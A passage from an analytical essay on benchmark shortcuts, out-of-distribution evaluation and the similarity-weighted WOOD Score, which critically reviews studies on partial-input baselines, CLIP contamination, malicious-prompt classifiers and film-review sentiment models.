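Every model did much better than guessing. The paper also claims that accuracy without the image always exceeded the gain from adding it, but this doesn't fit its own numbers for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks. That model scored highest with the images and lowest without them. It may make more use of the images, or it may decline to answer more often when no image is provided.

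Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public portion of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Without access to any X-rays, it beat all the leading image-reading models on the held-out test and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

A model can get such a result without knowing medicine if the questions are predictable enough. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish patterns in a benchmark from general knowledge that a model brings to it. A model may answer a question about a refrigerator's height without looking at the image because it knows how tall refrigerators usually are, but that knowledge isn't peculiar to the dataset. By contrast, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, have the answer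 "2", a pattern peculiar to that dataset.

To tell the two apart, Brown and colleagues divided each test into parts and, for each part, trained a text-only model on the others and tested it on that part. On VSI-Bench, the training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. On the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a predecessor of MMMU-Pro, it made almost no difference, although GPT-4o had answered 52.3% of them without the image. So GPT-4o's success on MMMU probably came mostly from knowledge, and only the VSI-Bench result clearly supports premise 1.

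They also trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made from the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose almost as much without the videos (from 25.9 to 44.7) as with them (from 36.7 to 57.1). The higher score with the videos therefore may not reflect a large improvement in spatial reasoning.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training does so little to discourage this. Let $Q$ be a question, $V$ its image and $A$ the answer. They compare the best possible training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) with the best loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image, and show that

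$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{no image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the answers are easy to predict from the questions, $I$ is small, and a model gets almost no penalty for ignoring the image, even with more data from the same source.

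Some benchmarks do require models to use the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes one on which models got 40% to 69% of the basic questions right with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the images from a single benchmark hardly changed models' scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points on others. On one five-option task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B got 100% without any image.

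### Whether the full model takes the shortcut

A partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but a model that sees the whole item may not use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only half of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees all of it may still learn to do the task properly.

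The objection applies even when researchers test an already trained model on partial inputs instead of training a new one on them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the model may never have been trained on such inputs, so its response to one may be weak evidence of how it treats a complete input. When Gemini answers a question about a missing microscope image, that doesn't prove it would have ignored the image.

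Feng and colleagues show that a dataset can pass a partial-input test and still contain patterns that let models cheat. They made a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence, and the two words give away the answer only when combined. A model that sees one sentence can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can get the answer from the code words alone. The original SNLI has milder cases. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, even though that noun looks useless to a person.

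To find out whether a particular model uses a shortcut, researchers can give it complete items in which the pattern no longer predicts the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote such items by hand for SNLI. They took items that a simple model had got right, mostly from the second sentence alone, and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one item, the first sentence said that a little girl was walking an ox in a green field, and the second contradicted it by saying that she was riding the ox in a desert. The new first sentence has her riding the ox through the Sahara. A second annotator checked the labels.

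A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept giving the old answers. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right on average, so it was clearly using the first sentence. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test, and it got only 42% right when the answer changed from neutral to entailment. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because although RoBERTa usually used the context, some of its accuracy seemed to depend on patterns that the edits broke.

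*SurgCheck* (2026) gives a clearer case of a model taking the shortcut. It tested one model, LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B, after fine-tuning on questions about surgical images. On questions about the action in the image, the model scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. When the researchers kept the image but removed much of the bias from the questions, the score fell to 29.7. Either comparison alone would leave room for doubt, since the new questions might be harder, but together they show that removing the clues in the wording lowered the score far more than removing the image. Some other categories, including questions that needed spatial understanding, showed the opposite pattern, so the model didn't rely on shortcuts for everything.

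A simple edit can also show whether a model is exploiting such a pattern on a single question. Balepur and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, the model chose the engine because the others belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the bottle, which was wrong. This shows only how the model answers without the question.

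Ahmed and colleagues kept the question but replaced the image with a blank one or one of something else. Ten open models responded to between 45% and 88% of these inputs as though they had the right image. This is a serious fault in a medical system, where someone may upload the wrong scan. It is weaker evidence about benchmark scores, because a model that answers without the right image may still use that image when it is there.

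Premise 1 therefore holds for some models on some benchmarks, including recent ones, but the size of the effect varies widely. A high score on a partial-input test is a reason to suspect a benchmark, but subtracting it from a model's score doesn't give the model's true ability.

### Repairing the data

One way to fix flawed datasets is adversarial filtering, in which designers use models to find items that are too easy to guess, then replace or remove them. In SWAG and HellaSwag, two sentence-completion tests, the designers replaced machine-written wrong options that classifiers could easily reject. A later method, AFLite, removes whole items. It trains classifiers on some of the data, has them predict the rest, removes the items they predict most reliably, and repeats this on what remains.

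Filtering out questions can make a benchmark harder to exploit. When Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, the gap between their trained video model's scores with and without the videos widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

Filtering can also create new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a designer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then signals that the answer is not contradiction. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on the answer options could solve 93% of GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, from the options alone, compared with 87% of HellaSwag itself. A filter also protects only against models like those used to build it. Feng and colleagues note that BERT easily solved SWAG, a filtered dataset.

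Another problem is that removing questions that models get right automatically lowers their scores. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But three models guessing independently at random would remove about 58% of a four-option test. After the filtering, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. Second and third place changed on two of them, but only by a margin of one or two points on 428 and 514 questions.

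Designers can instead have people write new items that fool a model, as in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). Models given only the second sentence of each pair did poorly, but in the last two of the three rounds, RoBERTa did little better when given both sentences. Bowman warned against using datasets collected this way to judge a model's absolute ability.

The group behind the WOOD Score had its own proposal for the data. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020), in *DQI*, object that filters only keep or delete an item and don't tell its writer what was wrong with it. Their Data Quality Index instead gives a dataset a score with seven components. Six concern the dataset's vocabulary, how often words and phrases occur overall and with each label, and how similar words and sentences are to one another. The last compares the test set with the training set:

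$$\text{DQI}_7 = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \max_{t} \, \text{sim}(x_i, t) - s^{*} \right| + 1}$$

For each of the $n$ test items $x_i$, the formula finds the most similar training item $t$ and measures how far their similarity is from a target $s^{*}$. The closer these similarities are to the target, the higher the score. The index could warn crowd workers while they are writing, before anyone has paid for a biased dataset.

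When Mishra and colleagues used the index to check AFLite's filtering of SNLI, its results differed from AFLite's decisions for 47% of the items AFLite had kept and 25% of those it had removed. The comparison shows only that the two methods give different results, though the researchers take it as evidence that AFLite misses several kinds of bias. The index also depends on thresholds that they set by hand on 0.01% of the data, and they leave how to combine its seven components to experiment for each task and dataset.

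All these remedies require rebuilding a benchmark or at least deciding which items to throw away. The WOOD Score keeps every item and changes only how much each one counts.

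## What counts as out of distribution

A score that gives unfamiliar items more weight needs a way to decide which items are unfamiliar. It also relies on premise 3, the claim that spurious biases no longer help a model score points on those items. Whether that claim holds depends on how the test differs from the training data.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $P_{\text{tr}}$ and $P_{\text{te}}$ be the distributions that the training and test items come from, $x$ an input such as a film review, and $y$ its correct label. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not:

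$$P_{\text{tr}}(x) \neq P_{\text{te}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{te}}(y \mid x)$$

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to test models that read both images and text. A classifier trained on short reviews by experts faces a covariate shift when it has to label long reviews by ordinary viewers.

In a label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the reviews with a given label look the same as before. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of favourable reviews and 80% of unfavourable ones. If half of all reviews are favourable, its accuracy is 85%. If only 10% are favourable, its accuracy falls to 81%, and two thirds of the reviews it labels favourable are unfavourable. This can happen even if every review closely resembles one in the training set.

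In a concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. The company might decide to count lukewarm reviews ("decent, nothing more") as unfavourable instead of favourable. The classifier could then get a test review wrong even if it was a word-for-word copy of a training review. A metric that gives familiar items less weight would make this failure harder to see.

Similarity to the training data is therefore a guide to covariate shift only, and even a covariate shift doesn't always expose a shortcut. If the shortcut relies on a feature $z(x)$, such as the word "not", it loses accuracy only when the relation between the feature and the answer changes for the worse, which requires that

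$$P_{\text{te}}(y \mid z(x)) \neq P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid z(x))$$

The magazine's understated critics changed that relation, but a difference in length, subject or dialect alone doesn't necessarily change it. So premise 3 is true of some shifts and false of others, and we can't tell which from their distance from the training data.

### Choosing, holding out and collecting

The easiest way to obtain OOD items is to pick the items in an existing test set that are least similar to the training data, since nobody has to write or label anything new. The WOOD Score takes a similar approach, using semantic textual similarity (STS), a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. But the evaluator needs the training data, and if the test set came from a random split, even its least similar items may still be fairly close to that data.

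Evaluators can get a larger shift by holding out a whole source. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. The malicious prompts included requests for dangerous information, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads). He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations as it processed the prompts.

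In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with holding out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. The table shows the AUC for classifiers built on four language models. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

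| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the Llama classifier, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Both Qwen classifiers were slightly ahead of it in cross-validation but well behind it on held-out datasets.

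After Fomin merged two of the datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could use a prompt's source as a shortcut to the right label. The Enron emails, for instance, were all harmless. A second classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time. However, there was also a large gap on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, where recognising the source isn't enough to label a prompt correctly.

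Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. When he disabled 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, the AUC fell by only 0.1 points, possibly because other features took over. A held-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack that the other datasets lack, so the classifier had no chance to learn it. And the held-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scores may not be on the same scale. The result is good evidence of score inflation, since cross-validation overstated how well these classifiers would do on a new source, but weaker evidence that spurious biases caused it.

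Lin and colleagues instead collected atypical cases. They started from four public collections of photographs, two of them of city streets, in which people had already labelled the objects. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched its photograph. A pair of name and photograph failed if its score was below 0.05 or if another name scored higher. Pairs that failed with only one model went into a simple set, and pairs that failed with both went into a hard set. For each pair, the model under test has to answer whether the photograph contains the object and, separately, whether it does not, so random guessing would score about 50%.

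GPT-4o scored 91.95% on the ordinary set, 73.37% on the simple set and 65.13% on the hard set. Most of the other nine models also scored 20 to 30 points lower on the hard set than on the ordinary set. But the ordinary set excludes every flagged pair, so this compares pairs that both older models handled well with pairs that both handled badly. Any model that shares the older models' weaknesses will do worse on the hard set, whatever causes those weaknesses.

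The objects are common, such as people, animals and vehicles, but Lin and colleagues count an object as OOD if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. A handbag half hidden under a kitchen table would qualify, though it seems more natural to call it hard to see. Under the second rule as written, only one name per photograph can outscore all the others, so in a picture of a dog and a ball, at least one of them gets flagged however clearly both are visible.

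### Outside the web

Whether a photograph is out of distribution depends on a model's training data, which developers rarely publish. Lin and colleagues studied 50 open models with public training data. They applied the same selection rule to photographs from that data and checked whether the accompanying text mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the models, they could put the share of such mentions at 5% or less. This shows that the text rarely described the particular handbag in a photograph, but the models may have been trained on thousands of other examples of handbags.

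Because the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini is secret, the researchers inferred from the models' scores that the items were presumably OOD for them too. Those scores fell about as much as the scores of two open models. This reasoning is circular if the question is whether unfamiliarity caused the fall, because items that are merely difficult would lower the scores in the same way.

CLIP has received a more careful investigation. It is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions from the web, and it classifies a picture by choosing the caption that fits best. It did far better than models trained on ImageNet's photographs at recognising the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, which cover the same classes. The drawings are clearly OOD for a model that has seen almost nothing but photographs. But the web is full of drawings, and Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does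 CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, asked whether CLIP had simply seen similar ones. They worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train an open version of CLIP. For a test image $t$ and training set $D$, they measured

$$s(t) = \max_{x \in D} \, \text{sim}(t, x)$$

which is the similarity between the test image and its closest match in training. On sketches without a close match ($s$ around 0.38), CLIP's accuracy was 35%. On sketches with a duplicate in the training data, it reached 69%.

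A similarity-weighted score relies on this pattern, but the pattern is only a correlation, since the sketches without a match might also be worse drawings. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data. They began with about 201 million images, including ImageNet's training photographs, and a CLIP model trained on these got 50.2% of the sketches right. They then removed the 8.3 million images that were closer to a sketch than any ImageNet photograph was, and trained a new model on the rest. It still got 44.8% right. They estimate that a model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get only about 14%. Close matches therefore accounted for five or six points of the first CLIP model's roughly 36-point advantage.

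A year later, members of the same group found a gap in this reasoning. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contains close copies of test items, from domain contamination, where it contains other items of the same kind. Removing the images closest to the test images had dealt only with sample contamination. A training set the researchers had pruned this way for six benchmarks at once still contained at least 12 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. They built a classifier to separate renditions from photographs, selected 57 million photographs, and trained CLIP on those alone. This model did significantly worse on renditions. They concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

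Their method requires a rule for separating photographs from renditions. In 2023 the group had not tried to separate them, because it was unclear whether a tattoo, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph, should count as a sketch. In 2024 they classified images by texture, counting those with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. With the classifiers at their strictest settings, 64% of the web images fell into neither category.

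The two CLIP studies point to a weakness in metrics like the WOOD Score, which rely on similarity to the closest match in the training data. Such a metric would treat a sketch of a dog as unfamiliar if the training data contained no similar sketch, even if it contained millions of other sketches and millions of pictures of dogs. Similarly, a sonnet about tax law may have no close match on the web, but a language model has been trained on many sonnets and a good deal of tax law. The sonnet is new enough for a test meant to rule out memorised answers, but not for one meant to find out how a model handles a kind of text that was missing from its training data.

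### Unfamiliar, difficult, ambiguous and mislabelled items

A model can do badly on an item for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The invented reviews below are test items for a classifier trained on American newspaper reviews.

| Kind of item | Review and its label | How to read a low score on such items |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | "Pure dead brilliant, so it wis." (favourable) | The model has not generalised to Scots, though it may be good at the reviews it was trained for. |
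| Difficult | "It would be wrong to deny that the film fails to disappoint." (favourable) | The model handles stacked negatives badly, even in ordinary English. People make mistakes here too, so their score belongs beside the model's. |
| Ambiguous | "You won't believe what he does with the ending." (unfavourable) | The score says little about the model, because readers would disagree as well. |
| Mislabelled | "A masterpiece from first frame to last." (unfavourable) | The model is probably right and the label wrong. A high score would be more worrying, as a sign of contamination. |

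Only the first of these is evidence about generalisation in the sense of the 2020 argument. Asking several people to relabel the items will usually identify the last two kinds. If people disagree about an item's label, the item is ambiguous. If they agree on a label that differs from the original, the original is probably wrong.

This check is especially important when designers choose items because models fail them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reviews have the wrong label, and a model's answer conflicts with the label on 18 of those and on 98 of the other 980. If a designer keeps only the 116 conflicts, nearly 16% of them are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the original set. OODBench selects its items in a similar way, and Lin and colleagues checked only samples of them by hand.

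Separating unfamiliar items from difficult ones takes an experiment. The evaluator trains a second model on data that includes the unfamiliar source and tests it on new items from that source. If it does well, the items were only unfamiliar. Fomin reports what amounts to this comparison for six datasets. On one called jayavibhav, a classifier got 94.5% right if its training data included other prompts from the same dataset, and 69.1% if it didn't, so most of the errors came from unfamiliarity. On another, deepset, the figures were 80.2% and 77.7%. Seeing more of that dataset barely helped, which suggests that its prompts are difficult, ambiguous or badly labelled. (The first deepset figure rests on only 116 prompts, and the two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it.)

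Lin and colleagues tried to show in another way that their items were not merely difficult. They used an object detector, YOLOv8, to find 2,641 difficult items in COCO, one of their four collections, and tested nine models on these and on their hard OOD items from COCO. Gemini lost 6 points on the difficult items and 25 on the OOD items, while LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, lost 33 and 15 respectively. Only 206 of the 5,079 OOD items (about 4%, misprinted in the paper as 0.0406%) were also on the list of difficult ones, so the two sets are certainly different. But an object detector has different weaknesses from a model that matches captions to images, so the comparison may show only that the items difficult for YOLOv8 are not the ones difficult for CLIP and BLIP-2.

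### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that unreliable and biased systems score too highly on standard benchmarks, but they object to replacing IID tests with adversarially constructed OOD tests. They argue that such tests guarantee current models will do badly but obscure the abilities a benchmark ought to measure.

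Part of their argument is that if designers keep only the items that some model fails, they stop testing what the model can already do, although those skills are part of the ability in question. A reading test without any question that BERT can answer covers only the kinds of questions BERT fails, which may be a narrow and odd selection of what reading involves.

They also point out that a model can score highest on such a test by making different mistakes from the model used to build it, even if it doesn't make fewer. Suppose the filtering model labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly and the designers keep the 200 it got wrong. A new model with the same accuracy but unrelated errors will get about 160 of those 200 right. The new model therefore scores about 80% on the test and the filtering model scores 0%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set of reviews.

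The usual reply is that IID tests miss failures. No amount of testing on the old sources would have revealed how much worse Fomin's classifiers would do on new ones. Bowman and Dahl prefer to build better benchmarks, with broader coverage, more reliable labels, enough items to detect small differences, and some penalty for socially biased models. Broader coverage would help, because a test that drew on many publications would include some understated critics, and the one-word classifier would lose points on them. But designers can only include the sources they think of, and a model trained on all of those may still fail on a new one.

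The objection is convincing against tests built from items that models have failed, including much of OODBench. It is weak against holding out a whole source, because Fomin left out each dataset in turn, including those on which his classifiers did well. It also mostly doesn't apply to selecting or weighting items by their similarity to the training data, since an evaluator can do that before any model has answered a question. But the similarity measure has to pick out reviews like those of the understated critics, not just reviews that are unusually long or oddly spelled.

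## How the WOOD Score works and what its first test found

The WOOD Score uses semantic textual similarity (STS) to the training data to decide which test items are unfamiliar. Researchers had studied STS for years before anyone used it to weight a benchmark. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes an annual contest, held since 2012, in which programs rated the similarity of sentence pairs and the organisers compared these ratings with people's. People rated each pair from 0 to 5. Sentences about a bird bathing in a sink and a "birdie" washing itself in a water basin get a 5 because they mean the same thing. Sentences about birds flying out of a nest and birds flying into it get a 2 because they share some details. Sentences about a dog running through snow and a racing driver in mud get a 0.

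A common way to compute such a number is to turn each text $s$ into a list of numbers, a vector $\mathbf{v}(s)$, and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\mathbf{v}(s_1) \cdot \mathbf{v}(s_2)}{\lVert \mathbf{v}(s_1) \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}(s_2) \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On English sentences, the best programs often reached a correlation of 70% to 80% with human ratings. But the English sentences in the 2017 contest averaged about nine words. A full-length film review may praise the acting and condemn the plot, so a single number is a less informative measure of its similarity to another review.

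### From similarity to weights

*Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2020) turns these similarities into a score. For the 9,000 training reviews and 1,000 test reviews in the earlier example, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Compute the STS between every test review and every training review, which takes nine million comparisons.
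2. For each test review, find the $b$ per cent of training reviews that are most similar to it, and average their similarities. If $b$ is 1, these are its 90 closest training reviews.
3. Sort the test reviews by this average.
4. Cut the sorted list into groups.
5. Give each group a weight, with the largest weight for the least similar group, and combine the groups' results.

The first four steps need neither the correct labels nor a trained model. Two years later, *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2022) presented this as a main advantage, since people can also judge how hard a question is without knowing the answer. The paper also specified the tool used to measure similarity, a BERT-based measure in the software library spaCy.

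The researchers tried nine values of $b$, from 1 to 100. A small $b$ compares a review with only the most similar training examples, while a large one compares it with the training set as a whole. Mishra and Arunkumar observed in their follow-up that the averages become more alike as $b$ grows, and tend towards 0.5 when it reaches 100.

Averaging also weakens the metric's protection against contamination. Suppose a test review has one exact copy in the training data, with a similarity of 1, and the next 89 closest training reviews each have a similarity of 0.6. The average is then about 0.604, barely higher than without the copy. If most other test reviews have higher averages, the metric will classify the copied review as unfamiliar and give it extra weight.

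In the general version of the score, each test item $i$ has its own weight $p_i$:

$$W = \sum_{i} E_i \, p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{a}{\sum_{t \in T_b(i)} \text{sim}(i, t)}$$

Here $E_i$ is the item's ordinary result, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $T_b(i)$ is the set of training items most similar to it, and $a$ is a constant. An item with half the average similarity of another gets twice the weight. When $b$ is 100 and every average similarity is near 0.5, the weights are almost equal, so the score ranks models much as plain accuracy does.

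For their experiment, the researchers used a simpler version with three groups:

$$W_{\text{acc}} = A_1 + 2A_2 + 3A_3$$

$A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the accuracies on the most familiar, middle and least familiar groups. The 2020 paper doesn't give a number to divide by so that a perfect model scores 100%. As printed, the formula gives a perfect model 600%, and no model can score below its plain accuracy. But the paper's chart shows WOOD Scores below accuracy, so the researchers must have rescaled them in some way. In 2022 Mishra and colleagues divided by the sum of the weights. This cancels out the general formula's constant $a$, although they still describe it as a way to control the score.

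### How far the score falls

For the three-group version, it is natural to divide by 6, the sum of the weights. The table uses invented accuracies, in percent, for three classifiers on three groups of equal size.

| Classifier | Most familiar | Middle | Least familiar | Plain accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96 | 92 | 84 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Q | 91 | 90 | 89 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
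| R | 93 | 90 | 86 | 89.7 | 88.5 |

P's weighted accuracy is $(96 + 2 \times 92 + 3 \times 84)/6 = 88.7$, two points below its plain accuracy. The size of the fall depends only on the first and last groups:

$$\frac{A_1 + A_2 + A_3}{3} - \frac{A_1 + 2A_2 + 3A_3}{6} = \frac{A_1 - A_3}{6}$$

For P, that is $(96 - 84)/6 = 2$. The middle group does not affect the result because its weight is exactly average. Even a classifier that got every familiar review right and every unfamiliar one wrong would lose only 16.7 points, and one that did better on the unfamiliar reviews would gain points.

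A similar rule holds for any weights. Let $w_i$ be the weight of item $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, and let a bar mean the average over all test items. The covariance of weight and correctness, which is negative when a model is wrong more often on heavier items, is

$$\text{Cov}(w, c) = \overline{wc} - \bar{w}\,\bar{c}$$

Weighted accuracy is $\overline{wc}/\bar{w}$. Substituting $\overline{wc} = \text{Cov}(w, c) + \bar{w}\,\bar{c}$ gives

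$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} - \bar{c} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, c)}{\bar{w}}$$

In P's case the mean weight is 2 and the covariance is −0.04, so the difference is −0.02, or two percentage points.

This rule doesn't refer to spurious biases or training data. If long reviews are harder than short ones, weighting reviews by length will lower the score too. A lower score therefore shows only that the model made more mistakes on the items the evaluator chose to count more, not that the plain accuracy was inflated.

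However, the weighted score is the accuracy a model would have on a particular mix of reviews. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 give the groups one sixth, one third and one half of the total, so P's accuracy would be 88.7% if reviews came in those proportions, with half resembling the least familiar group. That forecast is useful to a company that expects such a mix, but 90.7% is the better forecast if the reviews will come from the original source.

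The order of two models changes only if the leader falls by more than its lead plus the other's fall. With three equal groups, P must lose its place to Q when

$$(A_1 - A_3)_P - (A_1 - A_3)_Q > 6\,(\bar{c}_P - \bar{c}_Q)$$

P's gap between familiar and unfamiliar reviews is 12 points and Q's is 2. The difference of 10 is more than six times P's lead of two thirds of a point, so they swap. A lead of two points would have been safe, because P's gap would have had to exceed Q's by more than 12. For other weights, the models swap when

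$$\frac{\text{Cov}(w, c_Q) - \text{Cov}(w, c_P)}{\bar{w}} > \bar{c}_P - \bar{c}_Q$$

The choice of weights can decide the winner. P stays ahead of R with weights of 1, 2 and 3, but R wins by 87.6% to 87.1% with 1, 4 and 9. Both sets give unfamiliar items more weight, and the 2020 argument gives no reason to prefer either set.

### Ten models and two collections of film reviews

Mishra and colleagues took their ten models and both collections of reviews from *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The simplest model, bag-of-words, represents a review by the words it contains and ignores their order. Six others use word vectors from one of two published sets, word2vec or GloVe. They either average the vectors or feed them to a neural network, which is either an LSTM that processes the words in sequence or a convolutional network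 that processes short runs of words. The last three, BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa, are transformers already trained on large amounts of general text.

The researchers trained every model on SST-2's short expert reviews, then tested it on other SST-2 reviews and on the full-length IMDb reviews. The WOOD paper shows its accuracies only in a chart, but Hendrycks and colleagues published percentages from their own runs of the same comparison.

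| Model trained on SST-2 | SST-2 test | IMDb test |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| GloVe, averaged | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| word2vec, averaged | 81.4 | 76.4 |
| GloVe, convolutional | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| word2vec, convolutional | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| GloVe, LSTM | 87.4 | 82.1 |
| word2vec, LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 |

Every model lost accuracy on IMDb, but the transformers still ranked highest, in the same order. Below them, the clearest change was the word2vec LSTM's drop from fourth place to seventh.

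Mishra and colleagues then compared the models' answers with the similarity of each test review to the SST-2 training set, and report three patterns, which they illustrate with BERT Base:

- The model made more mistakes on less similar reviews.
- When it was right, it was more confident on the more similar reviews. Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to the label it chooses.
- When it was wrong, it was more confident on the less similar reviews.

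The last two patterns matter to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Wrong answers on familiar reviews tend to come with low confidence, so a person can catch them by checking the low-confidence answers. This works less well on unfamiliar reviews, where right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart by confidence.

WOOD Scores were lower than accuracy on both collections, and the drop was larger on IMDb. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest that the metric may be more effective on diverse data. If they divided the printed formula by 6 and used equal groups, the larger drop means only that the accuracy gap between the most and least familiar thirds was wider on IMDb. The drop doesn't measure how unfamiliar IMDb is as a whole, because the method sorts each test set separately. The most familiar third of IMDb gets a weight of 1, like the most familiar third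 of SST-2, even if it is less like the training data than anything in SST-2.

The rewrite of 2022 reversed the roles of the two collections, training on IMDb and using SST-2 as the OOD test. Again, the drop was larger on the OOD test. But this version also took off a point for every wrong answer, multiplied by the item's weight, which turns a weighted accuracy of $W$ into $2W - 1$. The total drop from plain accuracy is then

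$$\bar{c} - (2W - 1) = (1 - \bar{c}) + 2(\bar{c} - W)$$

The first term is the ordinary error rate, which would lower the score even if all the weights were equal. P would drop from 90.7% to 77.3%, and 9.3 of those 13.3 points would come from the penalty alone. Since models make more mistakes on OOD data, the penalty alone lowers their scores more there. The penalty doesn't change the ranking, because $2W - 1$ puts models in the same order as $W$.

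### Whether similarity tracks error

Both collections contain film reviews, which models must classify as praise or criticism. So the experiment can't show whether similarity would pick out the items that models get wrong in other tasks, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension. Even for film reviews, the researchers noted in 2020 that in some cases, including some with RoBERTa, error didn't rise steadily as similarity fell. They suggested adding measures of shared words and phrases.

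Mishra and colleagues reported in 2022 that error rose as similarity fell for the three transformers on both collections and for the three word2vec models on IMDb. These make up nine of the twenty combinations of model and test set. The researchers also found exceptions for BERT Base and RoBERTa when they varied $b$ and divided the test more finely. They suggest that the pattern is clearest in transformers because these models may be better at memorising their training data.

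Results from Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason for doubt. The similarity between two reviews doesn't depend on which one is in the training set, so the average over all pairs should be about the same whether a model is trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb or the reverse. But the word2vec LSTM lost about 10 points when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, and 26 in the other direction. BERT Base lost about four points in each direction. Similarity alone can't explain these differences, although averages over only the closest reviews might differ by direction.

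Familiarity is also harder to measure for transformers. The metric compares test reviews only with the fine-tuning reviews in SST-2, but BERT and RoBERTa had already been trained on far more text. A review can be unlike anything in SST-2 and still be written in a style that is common in RoBERTa's pretraining data.

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested T5 3B, a language model fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of tasks that includes SST-2. For 250 sampled items from each task, they measured how similar each item was to its nearest match in the fine-tuning data and in the web text T5 was first trained on. Neither similarity correlated with whether the model got the item right.

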